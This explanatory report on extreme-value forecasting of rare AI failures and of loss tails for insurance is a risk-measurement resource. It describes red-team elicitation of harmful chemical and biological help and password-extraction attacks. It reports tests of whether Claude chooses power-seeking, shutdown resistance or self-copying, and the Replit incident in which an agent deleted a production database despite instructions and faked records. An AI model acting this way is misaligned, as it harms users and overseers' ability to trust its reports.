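Taking ten times as many draws adds 2.3 to the exponential maximum and multiplies the Pareto maximum by 3.2. In the last row, it shrinks the gap between the maximum and the upper limit by nine tenths.

The largest of 100,000 draws is also the largest of 100 maxima, each taken from 1,000 draws. A limiting distribution must therefore keep its shape, apart from shifting and rescaling, when someone takes the largest of several draws from it. Only the three forms have this property, called max-stability, so no other limiting distribution is possible.

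The theorem assumes independent draws, but it extends to many series whose values are related if we add a correction θ, called the extremal index. *Accounting for Climate Change in Extreme Sea Level Estimation* (2022) gives an estimate of θ as one divided by the average size of a cluster of extreme values. If dangerous emails arrive in runs of five, perhaps because an annoyed customer keeps writing, θ is 0.2, and the worst of 100,000 emails is about as bad as the worst of 20,000 independent ones.

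The theorem also assumes that all draws come from one distribution. It does not determine which of the three forms applies or how large n must be before the limit is a good approximation.

### From test queries to a straight line

Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues at Anthropic applied this theory to elicitation probabilities in February 2025. Their method works as follows.

1. Draw m test queries from the same source as the queries that the model will receive in use.
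2. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each query.
3. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p).
4. Keep the ten highest scores, and treat the i-th highest as the score that a fraction i/(m + 1) of all queries exceed.
5. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of these fractions, plotted against the scores.
6. Extend the line to the fraction 1/n, where n is the number of queries in use, and convert the score at that point back to a probability.

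A p of 0.001 has a score of −1.93, a p of 0.5 has a score of 0.37, and a p of 0.99 has a score of 4.6. The score grows without limit as p approaches 1, so extending the line can never give a forecast above 1.

Using the line assumes that ln S(ψ) = aψ + b in the far tail, with a below zero. An exponential tail behaves this way and leads to the Gumbel form. Anthropic argues for that form partly by analogy with training, where the logarithm of a language model's error tends to fall in a straight line against the logarithm of the computing power used. Picking the worst of n queries is also a kind of search, and a larger n means more searching. The analogy makes a straight line plausible but doesn't prove it.

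The forecast follows in two steps. Let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds, so that S(Q(n)) = 1/n. Then

−ln n = a·Q(n) + b, so Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

Anthropic's paper prints ln n − b in place of ln n + b, apparently by mistake. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the formula with the plus sign. Converting the score back to a probability gives

−ln p = e^(−Q(n)) = e^(b/a) · n^(1/a).

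Since a is negative, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

Suppose the company tests 1,000 emails and finds that the top 1% have at least a 0.001 chance of making the agent wrongly delete a record, and the top 0.1% at least a 0.01 chance. These thresholds would be roughly the tenth-highest and the highest values in the test. Between them, −ln p falls by a third, from 6.91 to 4.61. The forecast assumes that it falls by another third with each further tenfold step in rarity, such as from the top 0.1% to the top 0.01%.

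| One email in | −ln p | p | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.001 | Test |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 0.01 | Test |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 0.046 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 0.13 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1.36 | 0.26 | Forecast |

For this line, a is about −5.68 and b is about −15.58. The formula as printed gives a p of 0.97 for the top 1% of emails, but the value in the test was 0.001, so Anthropic almost certainly didn't use the printed formula to compute its results.

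### Three measures of risk in use

Anthropic uses the line to forecast three quantities. The first is worst-query risk, the highest elicitation probability among the n queries. The forecast for the company's million emails is 0.26. The true maximum depends on which emails happen to arrive, so even a perfect line would not predict it exactly.

Behavior frequency is the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. In the example, the line reaches a threshold of 0.5 at about one email in 47 million. About once every 47 years, the company could expect an email that is more likely than not to cause a deletion.

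Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one failure when the model answers each of the n queries once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

To forecast it, the researchers draw elicitation probabilities at random. They take common values from the test results and values rarer than one in m from the line.

Aggregate risk can be high even when no single query is dangerous. If each of a million emails had a 3 in a million chance of causing a deletion, the worst-query risk would also be 3 in a million, but the chance of at least one deletion would be 95%.

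The worked example shows a milder version of this. Among 10,000 emails, the worst has about a 4.6% chance of causing a deletion. The chance of at least one deletion is about 39%, even counting only the riskiest 1% of emails. Over a year, that 1% would cause about 50 deletions. The ten riskiest emails would cause about two of those, and the 9,000 emails with a chance between 0.1% and 1% would cause about 25. A filter that caught only the worst emails would therefore prevent few deletions.

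### How accurate the forecasts were

Most of Anthropic's experiments concerned requests for help with 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 dangerous biological substances. The researchers used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals to generate 100,000 queries for each substance. They divided these queries into small test sets and larger sets that represented real use. They made forecasts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two base models behind them, all from 2024.

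Estimating every elicitation probability by sampling would have cost too much, so the researchers mostly used the probability that the model would write one fixed harmful sentence. A model can give the same information in many other words, so this stand-in is lower than the probability that matters. (Cheaper estimates such as those in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* might make the stand-in unnecessary.)

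The risk from the worst query in use can be forecast by extending a line fitted to the ten highest test scores. With 100 to 1,000 test queries and 10,000 to 90,000 in use, this forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A log-normal fit, which uses the mean and spread of all the test scores, was too low 72% of the time. With 900 test queries and 90,000 in use, the line's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time.

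The next table converts Anthropic's average errors, which it reports on a logarithmic scale, into factors.

| Quantity | Typical error of the line | Typical error of the log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | Factor of 47 | Factor of 235 |
| Behavior frequency | Factor of 6 | Factor of 4,500 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test queries | Factor of 19 | Factor of 330 |

Although 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability, the typical error was a factor of 47. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Many of the probabilities were extremely small, though, and confusing one in a trillion with one in a quadrillion rarely changes a decision. The average difference between forecast and true probability was below 0.02.

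A smaller experiment comes closer to what a developer needs. The researchers sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries per substance, and counted the answers that contained a telltale keyword. Their forecasts of worst-query risk were typically off by a factor of only 1.5. When no test query had an elicitation probability above 0.5 but at least one query in use did, the forecasts predicted this 75% of the time.

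Anthropic also asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, resist shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. The researchers varied the system prompt rather than the questions. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a business gives a model. The line's forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit. The line's advantage was smaller when no system prompt in the test had pushed that probability above 0.5, with errors of 0.14 and 0.18. These are the cases where a developer would most want a forecast.

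### Later tests on open models

Angell and colleagues made a simpler forecast from their 7,725 rewordings of harmful queries. They used 30% of the rewordings to estimate F(τ), the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability is at most τ. The chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is then 1 − F(τ)^n. The forecasts matched the results for the other 70% well, but the test was easy because the second set was only 2.3 times as large as the first and both contained rewordings of the same 309 queries. Because F comes directly from the tested queries, the method gives zero probability that a new query will exceed the highest value in the test.

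Schwarzer and Niekum tested Anthropic's method on eleven open models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. They used 85,601 real prompts marked as toxic in the public dataset WildChat, and counted a reply as a failure if it began with an offensive word. For every model, the method underestimated the worst query's risk for at least some numbers of queries in use. At the number where each model's forecast was furthest below the true risk, the true risk was 5 to 246 times the forecast, taking the median over 200 repetitions. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

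These results are a warning, but they don't contradict Anthropic's. Schwarzer and Niekum used only 44 test prompts and reported the least favorable number of queries for each model. In another experiment with one of the models and a similar measure of offensive replies, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 5,000 or 25,000. So a company can't assume the forecast will always err in the same direction.

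### Why the line can miss

Schwarzer and Niekum split the forecast error by cause. One part is noise from fitting a line to only ten scores. By a standard approximation, the slope has a standard error of about 45%. In the company's example, if the slope were too steep or too shallow by that much, the forecast for one email in 100,000 would be 0.07 or 0.35 instead of 0.13, even if the estimate for one in 1,000 were exact.

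The noise also tends to make forecasts too high. A random query exceeds the highest of 1,000 test scores about once in 1,780 tries, averaged on a logarithmic scale, but the method assumes once in 1,001. It therefore treats the highest scores as more common than they are, and the line forecasts too fast a rise. Other ways of assigning the fractions remove this bias but not the noise.

Curvature in the tail also contributes to the error. Normally distributed scores have a Gumbel limit, but the logarithm of their survival function bends downward. One value in 100 lies 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and one in 1,000 lies 3.09 above it. A straight line through those points puts one in 100,000 at 4.62, but the correct figure is 4.26. A tail heavier than exponential bends the other way and makes the forecast too low. Even a slight bend causes more error as the extrapolation gets longer.

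The most dangerous error occurs when the test misses a rare kind of query, like the one dangerous email in 100,000 in the earlier example. The line then describes only the other emails, even if it fits them well. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that if scores on common inputs reveal little about scores on rare ones, no forecaster who sees only the common inputs can predict the scores on the rare ones.

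Anthropic checked its forecasts over at most about three orders of magnitude, the distance from the company's 1,000 tests to its million emails. Forecasting from 1,000 tests to a billion chatbot queries would span six. Each further factor of ten is another chance for the tail to bend or for a new kind of query to appear, even though, as Anthropic suggests, the longer forecast takes only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot.

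The experiments also kept the kind of query the same in tests and in use, but real use changes over time. In OpenAI's deployment data, Williams and colleagues found that a typical rate of misbehavior varied more while one model was in use than between that model and its successor, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that risk scores in tests and in use can have almost the same distribution by two standard measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases.

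The company can allow for some kinds of change. If it assumes that emails above any given high level of risk will be at most ten times as common in use as in the test, it can make the forecast for ten million emails instead of one million. In the example, this raises the worst-query risk from 0.26 to 0.40. The new forecast depends on the tenfold limit, which the test can't confirm.

The method fails more badly against an attacker who adapts to the model, because the attacker doesn't draw queries at random. The forecast of 0.13 is for the worst of 100,000 random emails. An attacker who finds that email can send it 20 times, with a 94% chance of causing at least one deletion, and then vary the wording to find a worse one.

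### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that the forecast fits it better. They repeatedly split a large set of training prompts into a small test set and a larger set that stands in for use. They fit the line to the highest scores in the small set, measure its error on the highest scores in the larger set, and adjust the model's parameters to reduce that error. They also apply a mask, which blocks the part of each adjustment that would directly raise a prompt's risk.

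The main language experiment uses a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, with a secret password in its system prompt. Users try to extract the password, and about one prompt in 300 is an attack that an algorithm has optimized against the model. With 44 test prompts and 891 in use, the test usually contains no such attack. Before training, forecasts of the highest leak probability were typically wrong by a factor of about 57. After training, the typical error on new passwords was a factor of 1.8. Training the model directly not to leak the password improved the forecast much less, but both methods lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude.

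In a second experiment, a program learned to cross a grid while avoiding traps. The new method improved the forecast about as much as ordinary training for better performance did, until the researchers also corrected each forecast for its average errors on training tasks. In the first attempts with real toxic prompts, the trained models answered ordinary prompts mostly with asterisks, and Schwarzer and Niekum don't count the improved forecasts from those runs as evidence. A gentler version of the method left the model answering normally and cut the squared forecast error to about a third.

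A model's tail can become more predictable without becoming safer. For example, a model that leaked the password every time would be perfectly predictable. When Schwarzer and Niekum trained without the mask, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest leak probability on new prompts rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. In a matching run with the mask, the leak probability fell to a few in a trillion, but the squared forecast error rose from 2.9 to 6.4.

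Predictability still helps a company decide how much work to give an agent. The company can plan for a 5% worst case if it trusts that forecast, but a forecast of 1% that may be wrong by a factor of 50 is little help. Even so, it would make sense to lower the risk first, and to accept a change that improves predictability only if the measured risk doesn't rise.

The measured risk can also be misleading, because training may teach a model to score well without behaving well. The score in the password experiment covers only the first token of the reply, so a model could improve its score by leaking the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in a larger model by sampling 8,064 longer replies. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them, and the trained model in none. However, they tested only kinds of prompts that the training had covered. The method also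 requires access to the model's parameters, so a company that rents its model would have to ask the developer to do the training.

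## Estimating how large the losses can be

Even if the company knew the exact failure rate, it would not know how much each failure will cost. For open-ended losses, it also needs the tail index α. This number matters most, but the company has few data points for estimating it because statisticians use only the largest losses on record.

### Fitting a tail to recorded losses

The usual procedure has six steps.

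1. Collect the losses in dollars, counting all the damage from one fault as one loss.
2. Choose a threshold u, and keep only the losses above it.
3. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the excesses, the amounts by which those losses exceed u.
4. Estimate α, and repeat the estimate for several thresholds.
5. Test whether a log-normal distribution fits equally well.
6. Report the range of values of α that the data allow.

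The first step is to define loss. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems by their consequences, measures loss against a stated baseline, such as what would have happened without the system. If an AI agent handling emails causes $1,200 of damage, and clerks handling the same emails would have caused $300, the incremental loss is $900. Likewise, if engineers restore a $5 million database from a backup for $2,000, the loss to record is $2,000.

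The third step relies on a companion to the theorem about maxima. For most common distributions, the excesses over a high threshold approximately follow

P(excess > w) = (1 + ξw/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ is the same tail parameter as before, so α = 1/ξ for a power law. The analyst chooses the ξ and σ that make the recorded excesses most probable.

A low threshold lets ordinary losses distort the estimate of the tail, and a high one leaves few losses to fit. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, suggest keeping the largest 1% to 5% of losses as a rough guide. They also recommend plotting the estimate of α against the number of losses kept and looking for a range where it stays steady. The plot settles at about 0.85 for the costs of fighting wildfires in Alberta, but it never settles for returns on AT&T stock.

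The standard error of α is roughly α/√k, where k is the number of losses above the threshold. Reducing the standard error to 10% of α therefore requires about 100 losses above the threshold, or 2,000 to 10,000 losses in all. At 1,000 database failures a year, the company would need two to ten years of records, and it would probably replace the model several times in that time.

### The Hill estimator on five losses

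A simpler way to estimate α is the Hill estimator. If losses above u follow a Pareto distribution, then ln(X/u) has an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. The estimator is therefore one divided by the average of these logarithms:

α = k / [ln(X₁/u) + ln(X₂/u) + … + ln(X_k/u)].

Suppose the agent has caused five losses above $1,000.

| Loss | ln(loss/$1,000) |
|---|---|
| $1,200 | 0.18 |
| $1,500 | 0.41 |
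| $2,000 | 0.69 |
| $4,000 | 1.39 |
| $20,000 | 3.00 |

The logarithms add up to 5.66, so α is 5/5.66, or about 0.88, and the mean is infinite. Without the $20,000 loss, they add up to 2.67, so α is 4/2.67, or about 1.5, and the mean is $3,000. Whether the fitted model has a finite mean therefore depends on a single loss. An analyst may leave that loss out if it is a bookkeeping error, but not because it looks unusual.

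Even if the tail is exactly Pareto, the 95% interval for α runs from 0.29 to 1.81. Small changes in method also change the estimate. Chen and Wang's formula, with the smallest retained loss ($1,200 here) as the threshold, gives an α of 1.05. A common variant divides by k − 1 instead of k and gives 0.84. With five losses, the company cannot tell whether the mean is finite.

Analysts often check a generalized Pareto fit by plotting the average excess above each threshold, which should rise in a straight line. Chen and Wang warn that this check fails when α is 1 or less, because the average excess then doesn't exist.

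### Power law or log-normal

A log-normal distribution can look like a power law over the range the data cover. Take a log-normal with a median of $1,000 and a spread σ of 2. Between $10,000 and $100,000, the chance of exceeding a loss falls about as fast as under a power law with α = 1.07. The matching α is 1.6 between $100,000 and $1 million, and 2.1 between $1 million and $10 million. An analyst whose largest records are near $100,000 might conclude that the mean is barely finite, although the true mean is about $7,400.

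In 2009, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman set out the standard method for comparing two distributions. The analyst fits both to the recorded losses above the same threshold, calculates how probable those losses are under each, and takes the ratio of the two probabilities. A further calculation indicates whether a ratio that large could easily arise by chance.

An alternative to the Pareto distribution fitted to the five losses is a log-normal with a median of $1,000 and a spread of 1.52, restricted to losses above $1,000. The data are only 1.1 times as probable under the Pareto as under the log-normal, but the Pareto's mean is infinite, while the log-normal's is about $6,000. The company can't tell from the data which distribution is right, so it should report both.

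### Shadow means

A fitted α of 1 or less means that the model has left out the cap on the company's losses. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, propose a way to put it back. If Y is a loss between a minimum L and a known maximum H, they convert it to

Z = L − H · ln((H − Y)/(H − L)).

This barely changes losses far below H but stretches those near H toward infinity. With a minimum of $1,000 and a maximum of $10 million, a loss of $20,000 becomes about $20,020, while one of $9 million becomes $23 million. Since Z has no upper limit, the analyst can fit a power law to it, then convert the fitted distribution back to the original loss scale and compute its mean. Taleb and Cirillo call the result a "shadow" mean because it isn't directly visible in the data.

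The next table gives shadow means for losses above $1,000 when Z follows a Pareto distribution.

| α | Maximum loss of $1 million | $10 million | $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | $21,400 | $45,100 | $92,300 |
| 0.88 | $10,600 | $16,200 | $23,500 |
| 1.5 | $2,890 | $2,970 | $2,990 |

At α = 1.5, the maximum hardly affects the mean. At α = 0.88, a tenfold higher maximum raises the mean by about half, and at α = 0.7 it doubles the mean. The five losses averaged $5,740, well below every figure in the first two rows. The recorded average is also well below the estimated mean for wars, where the maximum death toll is the world's population. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), the shadow mean of the death toll is almost three times the recorded average when the analysis includes smaller wars.

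The treatment of losses near the maximum also affects the estimate, though less. At α = 0.88 and a maximum of $10 million, the smooth conversion gives $16,200. Discarding losses above the maximum and rescaling the rest gives $14,600, and counting each of them as exactly $10 million gives $17,600. The last method suits a company that can lose no more than it is worth.

The right maximum depends on whose losses are being estimated. Taleb and Cirillo suggest a firm's capitalization as the limit on its losses. But if the agent sends customers' medical records to strangers, the harm to those customers can exceed the company's capitalization. A regulator would therefore need a higher maximum than the company's accountant, which would give a much higher mean when α is low.

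### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Banks and insurers often summarize a loss distribution with one of two numbers. Value at risk at the 99% level is the loss that only 1% of outcomes exceed. Expected shortfall at the same level is the average loss in that worst 1% of outcomes.

Value at risk does not measure how large the worst losses are. If every loss beyond the 99% value at risk became a hundred times larger, the value at risk would stay the same, because those losses would still make up 1% of outcomes. Expected shortfall would rise nearly a hundredfold. For example, the two distributions from the first section both average $2,000 per mistaken database change. At the 99% level, the exponential distribution has a value at risk of $9,200 and an expected shortfall of $11,200, while the Pareto with α = 2 has a value at risk of $10,000 and an expected shortfall of $20,000.

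Expected shortfall is infinite when α is 1 or less, unless the model includes a maximum loss. At α = 0.88, value at risk for one loss above $1,000 is about $184,000 whether the company is worth $10 million or $100 million. If losses are capped at the company's worth, expected shortfall is $1.1 million for the $10 million company and $1.9 million for the $100 million company. Expected shortfall takes the worst losses into account, so it depends on how large the model assumes they can be.

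*R-BED* allows either measure only where the analyst can defend a loss distribution. Otherwise, it recommends stress scenarios, such as the failure of a component that many systems share. The company could work out what it would cost if the agent corrupted the customer table, the backups copied the corruption for a week, and staff had to rebuild the records from emails. This would show whether the company could survive such a loss, though not how probable the loss is.

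### Severity data on AI failures

No public record of AI losses in dollars seems large and consistent enough to fit a tail index. The closest is the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which held 1,498 incidents in June 2026. It rates the severity of each incident for ten kinds of harm, on an ordered scale rather than in dollars, as Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) describe in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*. They note that severity information in such collections is often noisy or missing, and that raters may disagree.

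Giudici and colleagues measured how unevenly the ratings are spread and found that environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harms were the most concentrated. This may help in choosing which incidents to examine first, but it can't establish a fat tail, because a scale with a highest level gives a $10 million loss and a $10 billion loss the same rating if both count as the worst kind. Only 314 of the incidents fall under "system safety, failures and limitations", the category closest to the agent's mistakes, while 567 involve malicious actors.

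*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) brings together insurers, brokers and researchers to assess whether AI agents can be insured. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which maintains a certification standard for agents and would gain from a larger insurance market. The company's index of public incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while its index of use grew about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over the two years, although the data are too noisy for strong conclusions, according to the report.

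Over a similar period, the largest losses appear to have grown. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, which the airline had to honor. News reports in 2025 covered a lawsuit by Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company that says it lost contracts worth tens of millions of dollars because of false statements by Google's AI search feature. Trout and colleagues also point to lawsuits over deaths. They conclude that the loss distribution "could become heavy-tailed" if nobody works to control the worst outcomes.

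That is a forecast, and the examples are weak evidence for it. At α = 1, a fourfold increase in incidents would by itself quadruple the typical yearly record. The rise from a refund to tens of millions is much larger, but these are prominent cases rather than a representative sample. In the real incident most like the company's database wipe, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database after being told to make no changes, then faked about 4,000 records. Trout and colleagues describe what it did but give no figure for the loss, which is another gap in the evidence.

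Many losses never become public. Companies settle claims privately, lawsuits take years, and an agent may produce plausible wrong answers for a long time before anyone notices. Insurers have claims data but tend to keep it private. The missing data could bias an estimated tail in either direction, since newspapers favor spectacular failures and settlements hide some of the most expensive ones.

### The nearest measured losses

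Analysts have fitted tails to several kinds of loss that resemble AI failures in some way. Chen and Wang collect the following estimates from other researchers' work.

| Losses | Estimated tail index |
|---|---|
| Cyber incidents | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Operational losses of banks, in eight business lines | 0.7 to 1.2 |
| Cost overruns of IT projects | Can be 1 or less |
| Detected fraud in firms | 0.65 |
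| Nuclear power accidents | 0.6 to 0.7 |

Operational losses are a bank's losses from failed processes, people or systems. Six of the eight indexes for banks were below 1, but only two were so far below it that chance would not easily explain the difference. The estimate for IT projects applies to the tail of the overruns, not to an ordinary project.

Cyber incidents are probably the best comparison for the agent, because both can damage many records through one account. But cyber losses usually involve an attacker, while most of the agent's mistakes are accidents. IT overruns don't involve an attacker, but they measure the cost of building a system rather than the damage it does.

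Pooling data from many firms can also create a fat tail that no single firm faces. Chen and Wang note that firm sizes themselves follow a power law with α near 1. If every firm's cyber losses were always between 1% and 2% of its worth, each firm would have a narrow range of losses, but the pooled losses would have the same tail index as firm sizes. The company should therefore check how much of the variation comes from firm size before using an α of 0.65 from pooled data as its own. An insurer that covers firms of all sizes faces the pooled distribution, so it can use the estimate more directly.

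*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a framework for pricing the risk of AI agents, uses data from related areas more cautiously. It maps 10,037 public cyber incidents to the kinds of loss in its model, such as unauthorized changes and financial abuse, and cites known losses ranging from small customer-service disputes to a billion-dollar disruption of payment systems. It uses these records only to check that its categories and range of losses are realistic, and does not estimate how often AI agents will lead to claims.

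*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) models AI losses by starting from the known loss distribution of a similar process without AI. The loss comes from this distribution with probability 1 − ε and from an added fat tail with probability ε. Experts choose ε and the tail's shape, and revise both as data arrive.

Suppose the company's clerks used to make database mistakes that cost $2,000 on average. The company assumes that the agent's mistakes cost the same, except that 1% of them come from a Pareto tail starting at $100,000. If the experts choose an α of 1.5 for that tail, the overall average is about $5,000. If they choose 1.1, it is about $13,000. Even if the clerks' records are excellent, most of the average comes from the tail, which the experts guessed. The method is still useful because it makes the guess explicit, so other people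 can challenge it.

### An argument from thresholds

Because there are so few data, a theoretical reason to expect fat tails would be useful. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) offers one based on catastrophe theory, the mathematics of systems that jump from one stable state to another.

Perrier describes an AI system with a control parameter c, such as computing power, the system's autonomy or the intensity of attacks. Below a critical value c*, the system stays in a safe state and causes no loss. Above it, the safe state disappears and the system jumps to a harmful one. Because c varies at random, it sometimes exceeds c*. If the loss grows as the k-th power of the distance c − c*, then a loss exceeds y only when that distance exceeds a constant times y^(1/k). The tail of the loss distribution therefore follows from the tail of the distribution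 of c.

This alone doesn't make the losses fat-tailed. If the chance of a large c falls as a power of c with index β, the losses have a tail index of β/k, so the mean loss is infinite if β = 3 and k = 3. But if the chance falls exponentially, every moment of the loss is finite, whatever k is. The losses are therefore fat-tailed only if c has a fat tail or there is some other source of extreme values, and Perrier provides no data on how any such parameter varies.

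The proof also combines two incompatible cases. Perrier's theorem assumes that larger losses occur at smaller steps past the threshold c*, so the loss is greatest just beyond it. In the later formula, a larger loss requires a larger step. The first case could produce a power law even if c had a thin tail, because the loss would grow without limit as c approached the threshold from above. But the harm would then fall as c moved further past the threshold, which is hard to picture for computing power or attacks. The argument gives a reason to look for abrupt changes in an AI system's behavior, but not an estimate of α.

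### How insurers treat AI losses

Insurers have to set prices without these estimates. Trout and colleagues estimate that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was "silent", meaning that it came from policies written without AI in mind. Under these policies, the insurer hasn't charged for the risk, and the customer can't be sure a claim will be paid.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording in the United States, made three AI exclusions available for commercial general liability policies, which cover a business for harm to other people. Its parent company, Verisk, says the broadest exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). Of the two narrower exclusions,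 one removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the other applies to products and completed work.

By April, W.R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed to use these exclusions or their own equivalents, as Rosanes (2026) reports in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*. A review of state filings found 2,369 records of such exclusions in force across 49 states by mid-2026. A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion, so this number doesn't show how many customers have lost cover. Jergler interviewed a lawyer who expected the number of customers affected to stay unclear until policies came up for renewal.

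Replacement cover is limited. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that no product from a state-licensed insurer (an "admitted" product) restores the cover that the exclusions remove. Trout and colleagues found specialist policies for AI failures with limits of up to $50 million, but describe them as expensive and often narrow. The exclusions would matter to the company if its agent defamed a customer in an email. A wiped database is mainly the company's own loss, so the company would seek cover under a cyber policy or a specialist AI policy.

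Low limits make sense if the tail is fat. Insurance normally works because independent losses average out, but this fails when the tail exponent α is below 1. If an insurer pools n independent losses with a power-law tail, the total exceeds a very large amount about n times as often as a single loss does, so the average exceeds a very large x about n^(1−α) times as often. With 100 policies, an extreme average is about 100 times rarer than a single loss that large if α = 2, but about four times as common if α = 0.7. A limit on each policy gives every loss a finite variance, so pooling works again as long as the losses are independent.

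Insurers also fear losses that are not independent. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for more than 80% of the business market for access to AI models, so one faulty update could lead to claims from thousands of customers at once. Policy limits cap the size of each claim but not the number of claims. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a year. It will pay an average of $10 million a year whether or not the claims are related. If they are independent, it will pay more than $20 million in fewer than one year in 600. If they all come from one shared model that fails once in a century, the insurer will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other.

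The insurance broker Aon has warned of such losses from failures at major technology providers, as Visavadia (2026) reports in *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses*. In *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent*, Rosanes (2026) covers research by the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen, who warn that losses can spread even among clients with different providers. Trout and colleagues list several ways this could happen: different models may share a weakness, many of them run on the same three cloud services, and one court ruling can make many AI users liable at the same time. They also note that many application developers keep a second provider's model ready as a backup. This helps when a model goes offline, but it would do little for a company whose agent has already deleted its data.

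For now, Trout and colleagues recommend excluding losses that come from failures of the underlying model and covering the rest. This exclusion is hard to apply. If the company's agent deletes a customer table, the model may have misread an email, the company may have written bad instructions, or an account may have had too many permissions. Without detailed logs, an insurer often can't tell which of these caused the loss.

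Policies also have to define what counts as one loss. After the 2001 World Trade Center attacks, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the two towers was one event or two. If a faulty model makes the company's agent corrupt 500 records over a month, a policy with a limit of $100,000 per loss might pay $100,000 in total or up to that amount for each record. Trout and colleagues suggest settling this in the contract, for instance by stating whether similar errors caused by the same bad data count as a single loss.

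## Why rare severe failures are underestimated

A company can follow every procedure described so far and still underestimate its risk. Some errors are as likely to raise an estimate as to lower it, but others mostly lower it. For example, 72% of the log-normal forecasts of worst-query risk were too low. Several of these errors can affect the same estimate.

### Short records

When losses have a fat tail, most are smaller than the average loss. For a Pareto distribution, the share of losses above the mean is (α/(α − 1))^(−α), which is about 10% at α = 1.15. If the smallest loss is $1,000, the mean is about $7,700, but half of all losses are below about $1,800. A short record probably contains none of the huge losses that raise the mean, so its average is probably lower than the true mean.

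A longer record helps, but slowly. In the table, half of all records of a given length have an average below the figure shown.

| Losses on record | Typical average (true mean: $7,700) |
|---|---|
| 1 | $1,800 |
| 10 | $3,300 |
| 100 | $4,400 |
| 1,000 | $5,300 |
| 1,000,000 | $6,700 |

As records get longer, the share of them with an average below the true mean approaches 1/α, or 87%. If many companies each recorded a million losses, about seven in eight would still get an average that is too low, and the rest would get one that is too high, sometimes far too high. The errors cancel across all the companies, but that doesn't help a company that has only its own record.

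Taleb and colleagues say that it takes 10¹⁴ losses from an "80/20" Pareto distribution to match the reliability of 30 normal observations. They give no derivation, and the figure depends on how one measures reliability. The average error of a sample mean shrinks as n^(−1/2) for normal observations and roughly as n^(−(1 − 1/α)) for Pareto losses with α between 1 and 2. The mean of 30 normal observations therefore has an average error 5.5 times smaller than that of a single observation. At α = 1.13, the same improvement takes about four million losses. With 1,000 database failures a year, the company would need 4,000 years to record four million, so it could not collect either number of losses in practice.

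Log-normal distributions can cause the same problem as power laws. Taleb and colleagues also show one in which 85% of values fall below the mean and half fall below 13% of the mean. Failure counts behave similarly when the expected number is small. If the agent wipes the database once in ten years on average, 61% of companies with such an agent will see no wipe in the first five years and may conclude that the rate is close to zero.

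The company can check its own records for fat tails by recalculating the average after every loss. The average soon settles if the tails are thin, but if they are fat it drifts down for long periods and jumps when a large loss occurs. An average taken between large losses is then probably too low.

### Uncertain parameters

Suppose an analyst's best estimate of α is 1.5, but 1.2 and 1.8 fit the data equally well. The analyst could use 1.5, or could calculate the chance of a large loss at 1.2 and at 1.8 and average the two results. The table compares the two approaches for losses with a minimum of $1,000.

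| Chance that a loss exceeds | Using α = 1.5 | Averaging over 1.2 and 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 25 |
| $100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 470 |
| $1 million | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 7,800 |
| $10 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 126,000 |

The difference is small at $10,000 but reaches a factor of eight at $10 million, where nearly all of the probability comes from the possibility that α is 1.2. The averaged tail therefore eventually falls as slowly as the fattest tail the analyst considers possible. The expected loss also rises, as the earlier example with the same values of α showed.

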